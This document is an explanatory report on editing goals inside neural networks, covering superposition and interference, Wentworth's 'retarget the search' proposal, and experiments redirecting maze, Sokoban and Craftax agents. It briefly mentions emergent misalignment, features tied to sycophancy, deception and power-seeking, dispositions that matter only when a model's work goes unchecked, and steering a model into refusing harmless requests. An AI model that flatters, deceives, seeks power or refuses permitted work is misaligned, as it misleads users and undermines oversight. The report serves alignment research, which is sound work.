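# Collateral damage from editing goals held in superposition

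## What would it mean to edit a goal inside a neural network?

Goal editing is a proposed way of aligning an AI system, or getting it to pursue what its developers intend. An engineer would find whatever determines the outcomes a trained neural network pursues and change only that, rather than rewarding good behaviour and hoping that the right aims take hold. Most of the difficulty is in leaving everything else unchanged. Networks may pack more concepts into their internal numbers than those numbers can hold separately, in which case changing one concept could disturb unrelated ones.

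A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are constants set by training, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes afresh for each input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, many of the activations of interest are in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. There is one such vector for each word or word fragment of the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to it as it has dimensions.

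### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents: the text is in French, say, or the code has a bug. Researchers usually model each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the activation vector as a weighted sum,

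h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present. A later layer can pick out a feature by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks built for the purpose. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, when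 each was absent 90% of the time.

The arrangement works because rare features seldom occur together, and the nonlinear steps in a network can filter out small errors. Its drawback is interference, in which one feature disturbs another only because their directions overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they coincide, and about 0.31 for neighbouring corners of the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

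Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers estimate them. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to expand the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuild the original vector from that list. Each number measures how active one feature is. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each word fragment. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model started to identify itself as the bridge.

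That is good evidence that the direction was related to the bridge, but weaker evidence that the whole list is right. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, and holding a feature at a chosen level is one form of it. Ablation removes a direction, a subspace or a component from the network's activity. A direct weight change overwrites particular weights with calculated values. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples, and usually changes many weights at once. This report counts all four as edits, although steering and ablation began as diagnostic tools. *From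 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, presents them as ways to test whether an internal variable affects behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause broadly harmful behaviour, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code gave toxic responses to ordinary prompts.

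### Retargeting the search

The boldest version of goal editing is "Just Retarget the Search", a strategy that the alignment researcher John Wentworth named in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It starts from the idea that a capable network might plan using a general-purpose search. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines this as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. For example, a route planner looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A procedure that calls itself on subproblems has to keep accepting new goals, which is much of why Wentworth expects the goal to be an input to the search rather than a fixed part of it. Training also tends to favour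 compact solutions, and one reusable search takes up less of a network than a separate routine for every task.

In such a network, the engineer finds the internal concept of whatever the network ought to aim at (what the user intends, for instance), finds the search process, and sets the search's input to that concept. If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network ends up pursuing something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Developers would still have to choose a good objective, a problem known as outer alignment. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and expected engineers to have to repeat it during training, while the search was only partly formed. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's December 2025 research update, still ends with retargeting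 the search, after a good deal of more basic work on abstraction.

The scheme works only if the network performs a search, the search holds its target in an identifiable slot, the network has a concept worth writing there, and the engineer can change the slot without changing anything else. Wentworth states the search and the concept as explicit assumptions and admits that either could fail. The post's list of problems omits the last condition, but the scheme depends on it because the rewrite must leave the planner's knowledge and skills unchanged.

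Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly objected to the assumption that a model would contain a search process. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Shah also doubted that training would favour search, because search takes a lot of computation. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work is in generating those plans. Changing the criterion for choosing among them may not achieve much if the old goal shaped them all.

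Wentworth replied that this treats search as guess-and-check, whereas good search narrows the options by working through constraints, using rules of thumb that depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide between any two points. Wentworth argued that the engineer should rewrite the top-level goal and leave the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah came to see this as a plausible design for a trained network, but still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training tasks. Shah also objected that retargeting needs very good tools before it is any use, whereas some rival schemes can make use of a partial understanding of a network.

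Another commenter brought up Stockfish, the chess program, which combines a search that could be retargeted with highly specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If it were told to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those rules would not help, and its table of solved endgames would probably need recomputing from scratch. This is an awkward objection for anyone worried about collateral damage, because the skill would be lost even in a network where no two features overlapped. The objection matters more the more the network resembles Stockfish. A system trained on one objective is more likely to contain rules that serve only that objective than a system that has to handle thousands of different tasks. Wentworth's argument therefore looks stronger for the general-purpose systems that people mostly worry about, but nobody in the thread had a measurement.

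Later critics questioned both the slot and what might go into it. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to define search well enough to look for it inside a network, but largely gives up because a definition that covers all the known varieties is too broad to be useful. A network also has a limited number of steps to produce each output, so it can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of rules of thumb. Many such approximations may have no consistent objective. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update worried that concepts such as love or humour depend on the makeup of human minds, in which case an AI might have a working slot but no suitable concept to put in it.

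### What a goal might be made of

These disputes leave open what someone editing a network's goals would be changing. Goal content, meaning whatever in the network determines which outcomes it pursues, could take quite different forms, and what counts as a clean edit depends on the form.

If a goal is an explicit target that a planner uses, as Wentworth hopes, a clean edit is easy to describe. An agent that used to cross a maze to reach some cheese now crosses it to reach the exit, and it gets around the walls as well as before. Researchers have tried similar edits on small trained agents.

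Goal content could also be a trait or value with its own direction, which influences behaviour in many situations without representing any particular end state. Templeton and colleagues found features related to sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, and reported that steering with features could change the model's preferences and stated goals. A clean edit to sycophancy would make the model flatter people less wherever it used to do so, but leave it able to recognise flattery or write a fawning courtier into a play. This is hard to achieve because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a direction that becomes active around deceit could be involved in any of them.

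A network may instead have no explicit representation of a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by following a fixed rule, without comparing possible futures, and a network could similarly run on a large collection of habits, each tied to particular contexts. Imagine a model that praises weak code, agrees with its users about politics and plays down bad medical news, each because of a separate rule learned in training. An observer might describe this as a desire for approval, even though no component of the network represents approval. A clean edit would have to change every habit that serves the supposed goal and leave the others alone. Fine-tuning might reach all of those habits, but steering along one direction probably would not. "Clean" is also hard to define here, because someone must first decide which habits belong to the goal. A single network could also use a planner for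 some tasks and habits for the rest.

### Interference and shared use

Collateral damage is any unintended change that an edit makes to behaviours or capabilities outside its target. It can result from interference or from shared use. In shared use, two behaviours depend on the same feature or circuit, so changing it changes both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of a network that implements a specific function.

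Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop flattering people, so its engineers find a direction associated with flattery and ablate it. The flattery stops, but the assistant starts getting tide times wrong. Flattery and tides are unrelated, but the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it can't keep all their directions at right angles. The flattery and tide directions have a cosine of 0.3. Because of this overlap, called interference, removing everything along the flattery direction also removes some of the tide information. In a wider network where the two directions were at right angles, the same edit would not affect the tide information.

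Now suppose the tide times are fine, but the assistant's letters of condolence have turned cold. The direction the engineers removed was an estimate of what the other person would like to hear, which the assistant used both to flatter and to console. This is shared use of a single feature, so extra dimensions would not have prevented the damage. If the tide times had been damaged instead, engineers who knew where the tide direction lay could have adjusted their edit to avoid it. To save the condolences, they would have to leave the feature in place and break its link to flattery, which is possible only if that link exists separately.

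In real cases, it is harder to tell shared parts from interference. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, and Templeton and colleagues could not say why. The feature might respond weakly to related ideas, which would make it a shared part; the SAE might have separated the features badly; or the cause might be interference. They also found that features with high cosine similarity tend to be related in meaning. High cosine similarity should predict interference, but the behaviours that have it are also the most likely to share parts. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can even split one feature of the network into several, so some apparent overlap may be one feature counted more than once. Damage to something close in meaning to the target is therefore poor evidence for either cause. Damage to something unrelated in meaning, such as tide tables,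 points more towards interference, unless the two share a part that nobody has found yet.

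## How does changing one feature disturb others that overlap it?

In the flattery example, editing one direction spoiled the tide times because the two directions had a cosine of 0.3. The size of the error depends on the type and strength of the edit. We can calculate it exactly with a little algebra, starting from the weighted sum of feature directions that Elhage and colleagues used in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Real networks are more complicated than this model, and some of the differences affect the conclusions.

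### Steering and ablation

Take h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d again and give every direction a length of 1. A layer that needs feature j can take the dot product of h with w_j. If c_jk is the cosine between directions j and k, this readout is

r_j = f_j + (the sum of c_jk f_k over every other feature k).

The sum is interference, and it exists before anyone edits the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) write almost the same expression for a small autoencoder in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, but they add a bias and then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

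Steering along feature i with strength s adds s w_i to h, which shifts the readout of j by s c_ij whatever the input. For example, pushing by 10 along the flattery direction adds 3 to the tide readout whether the user asks about tides or tax.

Ablation subtracts whatever part of h lies along w_i. That amounts to steering with a push of −r_i, so its size changes from one input to the next. Suppose only feature j is active. The part of it that lies along w_i is f_j c_ij, and subtracting that part leaves

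r_j = f_j (1 − c_ij²).

If the flattery and tide directions have a cosine of 0.3 and only tide is active, ablating flattery leaves the tide readout at 91% of its value. If flattery is active too, the ablation also removes flattery's contribution to the tide readout, which is an improvement unless the network relies on that contribution.

When two features overlap only slightly, ablating one disturbs the other less than steering does, because the effect of ablation scales with the square of the cosine between them. At a cosine of 0.1, ablating the first feature reduces the second's readout by 1%, while adding 10 units along the first feature's direction shifts that readout by 1 unit.

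### Three features in a plane

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use an example that is small enough to check by hand. Rock, paper and scissors share a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

- rock = (½, √3/2)
- paper = (½, −√3/2)
- scissors = (−1, 0)

Every pair has a cosine of −½. Heads and tails point opposite ways along a third axis, at right angles to the plane.

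Ablating scissors removes the horizontal coordinate, so rock becomes (0, 0.87) and paper becomes (0, −0.87). Each keeps 75% of its readout, as the formula gives, but the two now point in opposite directions. An input containing both rock and paper used to give a readout of 0.5 for each, but now they cancel and both readouts are zero. The network can still tell rock from paper when only one is present, so testing them one at a time would miss this larger loss.

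Elhage and colleagues measure this kind of crowding with a feature's dimensionality. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all features, including itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1. In the triangle, each feature has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension. After the ablation, rock and paper have half a dimension each.

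Steering towards a feature has different side effects from steering away from it. A push of 2 towards scissors lowers the rock and paper readouts by 1. A ReLU sets negative readouts to zero, so the push has no effect on them if neither is present, but it erases a rock present at strength 1. A push of 2 away from scissors raises both readouts by 1, so both appear present when neither is. Suppressing a trait could therefore activate features that point partly away from it. Neither push affects heads or tails, which belong to a separate group. The toy networks often sorted their features into such groups, with no interference between groups.

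### Sixty-five thousand features

Suppose a network has 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features, or sixteen per dimension. If the feature directions are random, the average squared cosine between two of them is 1/4,096, so a typical cosine is about 1/64. Ablating one feature removes about 1/4,096 of a typical other feature's readout, and ablating 100 removes only about 2.4%. If a small ablation badly damages another ability, either the overlap is far above the typical level or interference is the wrong explanation.

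Steering disturbs other features more. A push of s moves a typical readout by s/64, and the squares of these shifts over all the other features sum to about 16 times the square of the intended change, or 16s². This total is spread so thinly that even the closest neighbour among random directions would shift by only about 7% of the push. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives an upper limit on how far an edit can distort a model's output. The part of that limit that comes from the edit is this same total, which equals the squared push times the sum of squared cosines.

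Arranging the feature directions more carefully would hardly reduce their total overlap. Under the Welch bound, a theorem from 1974, the average squared cosine over all pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself, is at least 1 divided by the number of dimensions. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, each feature's squared cosines must therefore add up to at least 65,536/4,096 = 16 on average. A feature's overlap with itself contributes 1, so its overlaps with the other features must add up to at least 15 on average, compared with about 16 for random directions.

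Training can still affect which features overlap with others. If it gives one feature a dimension of its own, the other 65,535 have to share 4,095 dimensions, and the floor on their average overlap rises only from 15 to about 15.004. Giving 2,048 features their own dimensions would double the floor for the rest, to 30.

### Why most of the disturbance disappears

A shifted readout doesn't always change what the network does. In the toy networks, a negative bias followed by a ReLU sets small positive readouts to zero, along with the negative ones. If an idle feature counts as present only when its readout exceeds 0.1, then at the typical overlap of 1/64, a push must exceed 6.4 to make that feature count as present.

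Some overlaps are larger than typical, so the damage starts at a weaker push, but it starts abruptly. If 1 is the strength of an ordinary active feature, a push of 1 switches the target fully on and should bring no idle feature past the threshold. At a push of 1.6, about two of the 65,535 other features would cross it. About 1,500 would cross it at 3.2, and about 10,000 at 6.4. A push of 10, roughly the strength used in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, would falsely switch on about a quarter of all features in this idealised network. Strong edits should therefore do disproportionately more damage than gentle ones, which may do none.

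When the active features vary independently, with an average squared strength of 1, a push of s adds as much to Miller and colleagues' limit as s² extra active features would, so a push of 10 adds as much as 100 extra features. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 0.1 is optimistic, because about 41 ordinary active features with random directions would create that much background noise on their own. A network with hundreds of active features would need higher thresholds or a better arrangement of directions.

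Some evidence suggests that training reduces the overlap between features that are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both features are in use. They measure "effective interference" as the product of the cosine between two features, how often they are active together, and how strong they are when they are. When they trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, total overlap among the SAEs' features rose during training, but effective interference fell from its peak. This fits their proof that training tends to push features that are active together towards right angles. These are the SAEs' own features and may not match the model's. But Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in toy networks, where features that occurred together were nearly perpendicular if there was room,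 and the remaining interference was between features that never occurred together.

Ivanov and colleagues give marine biology and abstract algebra as two topics that can safely share dimensions because they almost never appear in the same text. But steering a model towards marine biology keeps that feature active all the time, even during an algebra problem, so an overlap that was harmless in training now has an effect. A goal edit that applies in every context is especially prone to this interference.

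Large language models seem to absorb small disturbances. A transformer has many layers after the edit that can filter them, while the networks in *Toy Models* had only a single ReLU. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes moving gradually from one activation to another after the first layer. The output barely changed for most of the way, then changed abruptly at a boundary. These boundaries were sharper in larger and more fully trained models.

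Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for a link with superposition. A network that computes with overlapping features has to remove the noise between them without also erasing the features, so it should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equal push spread over several. They rotated early activations in six language models and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations again did little. Rotating towards a likely feature direction, such as the difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home", caused a large change at a smaller angle than rotating towards an even mixture of two such directions. Mixing random directions had no such effect. The difference was small, as their fitted curve implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger.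 Interference from an edit is a mixture of thousands of directions, which might be easier to filter, but they tested only pairs.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the same robustness in terms of basins, regions of activation space into which later layers pull nearby activations. On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another. Llama 3 8B Instruct had one basin for refusing a request and another for complying, and moving the activation at a single position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Switching the model from English to Chinese also worked better when the steering strength was chosen separately for each activation, so that each landed in the intended basin, than when the strength was fixed.

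An edit has to be strong enough to move the target out of its basin but weak enough to leave everything else in place. Whether such a strength exists for a given goal has to be tested. Damage that appears suddenly could come from superposition or from a feature that two behaviours share, since a shared feature could also cause no damage until an edit pushed it over a boundary.

### Would a goal be as crowded as a fact?

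The calculation for 65,536 features assumes they are all equal, but in the networks Elhage and colleagues trained, the arrangement depended on each feature's importance and frequency. Less important features went into superposition first. In the pentagon of five features, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it. As it was made rarer, they moved closer, until the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

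*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports the same tendency in toy networks with up to 10,240 features. The most frequent features had overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, and the rare ones overlapped more. A goal that is active in most contexts might therefore have a dimension nearly to itself, while an obscure person's birthplace shares its dimensions with many other features. The Welch calculation shows that setting aside a dimension for the goal would add little overlap among the other features. If goals are represented this way, editing one should cause less interference than editing a rare fact.

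I would expect this to fail in several situations, and they include some of the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

In these experiments, a feature's importance means its effect on the training loss, which may have little to do with what people care about. A disposition that matters only when nobody is checking the model's work is a rare feature, and training would make it overlap with other rare features.

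At the other extreme, a goal that never varies may have no direction at all. The toy networks use their biases to supply the average value of any feature they do not represent, and a network could build in a constant goal the same way. That goal would not overlap with other features, but there would also be no direction in the activations for steering it.

Two features that nearly always occur together can also merge. When the toy networks had room for only one of a correlated pair, they stored the sum of the two and discarded the difference. A wish to please the user might merge with ordinary politeness in this way, and an edit would then change both. This is shared use caused by lack of room, so both explanations can apply to the same case.

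Even when a goal has its own dimension, editing it is safe only if the engineer finds the right direction. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, a push of 10 along it puts about 4.4 into the dimensions that other features share, which disturbs those features as much as 19 extra active features would. A feature that is active in most contexts also probably feeds many circuits, so a goal that interferes less with other features could be one that more circuits use.

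### What interference predicts

If interference causes collateral damage, four things should follow, each with a complication.

- Effects should be symmetric, because the cosine between two directions is the same both ways round. If pushing flattery by 10 moves the tide readout by 3, pushing tides by 10 should move the flattery readout by 3. This assumes that the network reads a feature along the same direction in which it writes it. Costa and Tolooshams show that cross-talk can be lopsided in SAEs that use separate directions for the two jobs. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron pattern in toy networks that stores two features with weights of 2 and −½ and reads them out with weights of ½ and 2. One feature then spills heavily into the other, with little coming back, and a second neuron suppresses the spill. One-way damage therefore does not rule interference out.

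- Damage should grow with overlap, in proportion to the cosine for steering and to its square for ablation. This holds exactly for readouts but only loosely for behaviour, because of thresholds and because an idle feature may have nothing to lose. Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, report larger effects at higher overlap.

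- Many of the damaged features should be unrelated to the target in meaning, since training can pack together things that never occur together. Prieto and colleagues complicate this. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia, and found that when space was tight or training penalised large weights, related words overlapped in a useful way. "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. Ablating "December" in such a network would weaken "Christmas" through overlap alone. Unrelated victims are good evidence for interference, but related ones do not count strongly against it.

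- Wider models should suffer less. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each word fragment in the vocabulary as a feature. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions would halve the typical cosine to 1/128 and raise the push needed to cross a threshold of 0.1 from 6.4 to 12.8. But in the toy networks, doubling the number of dimensions also doubled the number of features learned. If large models fill their extra room in the same way, the squared disturbances still sum to about sixteen times the squared push, spread over more features, and the benefit of width depends on how well the network filters small errors.

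## What happened when researchers edited the goals of small trained agents?

Small game-playing agents are convenient for testing goal edits because anyone can watch where the agent goes afterwards. Researchers train them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Several groups have redirected such agents, but they have published much less about what else their edits changed. Some of the edits seem to have altered what the agent perceived or planned rather than what it pursued.

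### False cheese and false progress

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as the number of steps from the cheese to the fork between the two routes, were right about whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing that it would was right in 71.4%. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

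About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, the move still changed in 11% of cases, so the channels must carry something besides the cheese's location that affects the route. Either other features overlap with the cheese feature, or the network uses the same channels for two purposes.

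The simplest edit set one activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Mini and colleagues scored this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the way to a target square. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores imply limited control over a whole path, because an agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.695 completes ten steps without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, although it can recover from mistakes. Control was weakest for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the old corner goal probably still influenced the agent. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts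 of the network also track it.

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with two vectors. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a "top-right vector" drew it towards the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the vectors did not interfere. But adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector did nothing. In the linear model, opposite pushes have equal and opposite effects, so a threshold or some other nonlinearity must be involved.

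Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edit therefore seems to remove information about where the cheese is, rather than the goal of reaching it. Setting channel 55 by hand would then give the agent a false location for the cheese. The agent would still pursue cheese, which may be why it can still find its way around.

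Something similar may have happened in a game with several targets. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it reaches a gem. In the network's later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and there was no equivalent of the cheese channels. In a test maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key only 52% of the time, and it was hard to predict which offset would select which object. The agent could still navigate, though at the largest offsets it more often collected nothing.

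The thesis traces this to strongly negative activations over the parts of the maze the agent has not yet visited. These activations rise towards zero as the agent collects each object, so raising them all at once imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. To check whether the shared channels were hiding a separate feature for each target, the author trained SAEs on two of the layers. Like the channels, the SAE features responded to several targets at different strengths. This favours shared use over superposition, although an SAE that failed to separate overlapping features could give the same result.

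### Changing a plan but keeping the goal

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that keeps a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the board in each of its three main layers. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a direction in the activations to predict something. From a square's vector, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction, so the predictions for the whole board amount to a plan. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

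The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at each square on the short route, and its direction for moving down the long route at the start of that route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 94.6% of levels when applied to the first layer and 98.8% when applied to the third. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56.2% and 80.6%. A failure could mean that the agent ignored the edit or that it tried the new route and got stuck, and the success rates do not distinguish between these cases.

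Random vectors of about the same size also produced the long route in 4% to 34% of levels, depending on the layer and the type of edit. Results varied widely between random draws. In 32 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.18, so some of these vectors may have pushed the plan features by accident.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a similar network directly from 59 of its 96 channels. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also found the weights that extend a planned path from one square to the next. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level, so editing a well-understood part can improve a skill.

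In all these Sokoban experiments, the agent's goal was still to get the boxes onto the targets. The experiments show that a network can carry out a plan that someone else has altered, which retargeting would need, but they do not test a change of goal. That difference mattered in a robotics experiment, where *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot controller's internal representation of the near future with one from a run that had a different target. The commands to the joints changed by 0.03 radians on average, but they favoured the new target by only 0.56 mm more than before, and the 95% interval included zero.

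### Transplanting a goal without finding it

The most direct test of retargeting used Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft in which an agent fights monsters, gathers materials and makes tools. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, also published as a project page called *Searching for Goals*, describes two attempts to change the goals of a transformer with about 5 million weights.

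Researchers first looked for goals in the agent's activations. Linear probes could predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. But probes given only the agent's observations did just as well, since the surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

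In the second attempt, the researcher edited the agent's weights. They fine-tuned copies of the agent on 12 new rewards, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a heavy penalty on changing the weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copies on the new rewards.

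Editing so few weights could redirect an agent with no readable goal because a goal can be in the weights without appearing in the activations. For example, an agent might score "attack the cow" at 2 when a cow is nearby and "chop the tree" at 3 when a tree is nearby. When both are nearby, it chops the tree. If one weight is edited so that the 2 becomes a 4, the agent attacks the cow instead, even though no activation ever represented a desire for cows. The reward rules also never varied during the original training, and a constant goal doesn't need a direction in the activations that a probe could find.

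The original agent could already do most of what the new rewards required. Fine-tuning may only have changed the relative strength of existing behaviours, and the researcher leans towards this explanation. The method also penalised the absolute size of changes, which tends to concentrate them in a few weights. The result shows that changing 500 or 50,000 weights was enough, but not that the goal was stored in them. Still, the choice of weights was not arbitrary. When the researcher repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas random selections would have had almost none in common.

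It is less clear whether the old skills survived, because the write-up gives scores only for the new rewards. Some must have survived, since an agent cannot make torches without wood, coal and a crafting table, and it needs a stone pickaxe to mine the coal. But an agent that hunts cows could lose the ability to mine and still score well. Even a score on the original game would be hard to interpret, since an agent that now pursues only cows should collect fewer of the other achievements, whether or not it still can.

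Researchers came closest to testing for side effects when they transplanted the weights for two goals at once. The agent mostly pursued both, so one transplant usually did not ruin the other. The sets of weights for some goals overlapped, especially those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. Both goals require exploration, survival and combat, so the overlap seems to come from these shared skills.

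### When a new goal spreads

Ordinary retraining also changes goals, and its side effects are easier to see. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then retrained them on a second goal. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents kept some preference for the colours and shapes of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. They also favoured objects that resembled the goals they had trained on.

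Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model that gives each object a vector. Training on a goal raises the value of every other object in proportion to how closely its vector aligns with the goal's. If the vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.5, the other object gains half as much value as the goal. An object whose vector is at right angles to the new goal's keeps its old value, which helps explain why old goals persist. The same rule applies to steering in a linear layer, but Brown and Young fitted the vectors to the agents' choices rather than measuring them inside the networks. An agent that seeks red crosses and then approaches black crosses may simply be using one cross detector for both.

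*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that learned to move towards places whose internal representations resembled that of its goal. When the researchers gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it reached the real goal. Overlap with a goal can therefore be enough to redirect an agent, although in this experiment the overlap was complete and the researchers created it deliberately.

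### Deciding in advance where a behaviour goes

An engineer who controls the training could avoid searching for the goal afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some weight updates during training so that chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network. The researchers tried this on an agent in a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent's network had two subnetworks, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a square whose type the trainers could see, the update went only to the matching expert.

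With the ghost expert switched off, the agent headed for diamonds. When the trainers could see only 5% of the squares' types, it did about as well as conventionally trained agents with six times as much supervision. Because the score penalised slow routes, this result shows that the agent could still navigate. That is less surprising given that each expert received the whole board as input and could learn to navigate by itself. Duplicating a skill is one way to make goals separable, but it would take a lot of resources in a system with thousands of skills. Cloud and colleagues point out that the method works only if what remains after the removal behaves coherently, which will not always happen.

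Removal did more damage in their language models. In one with 0.7 billion weights, they directed the updates for 20 virology-related word fragments into 80 units in each of eight layers, then deleted those units. At first, the deletion worsened the model's predictions more on ordinary text than on the targeted text. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. A rise of 1.94 means the probability of the correct next fragment fell about sevenfold on average.

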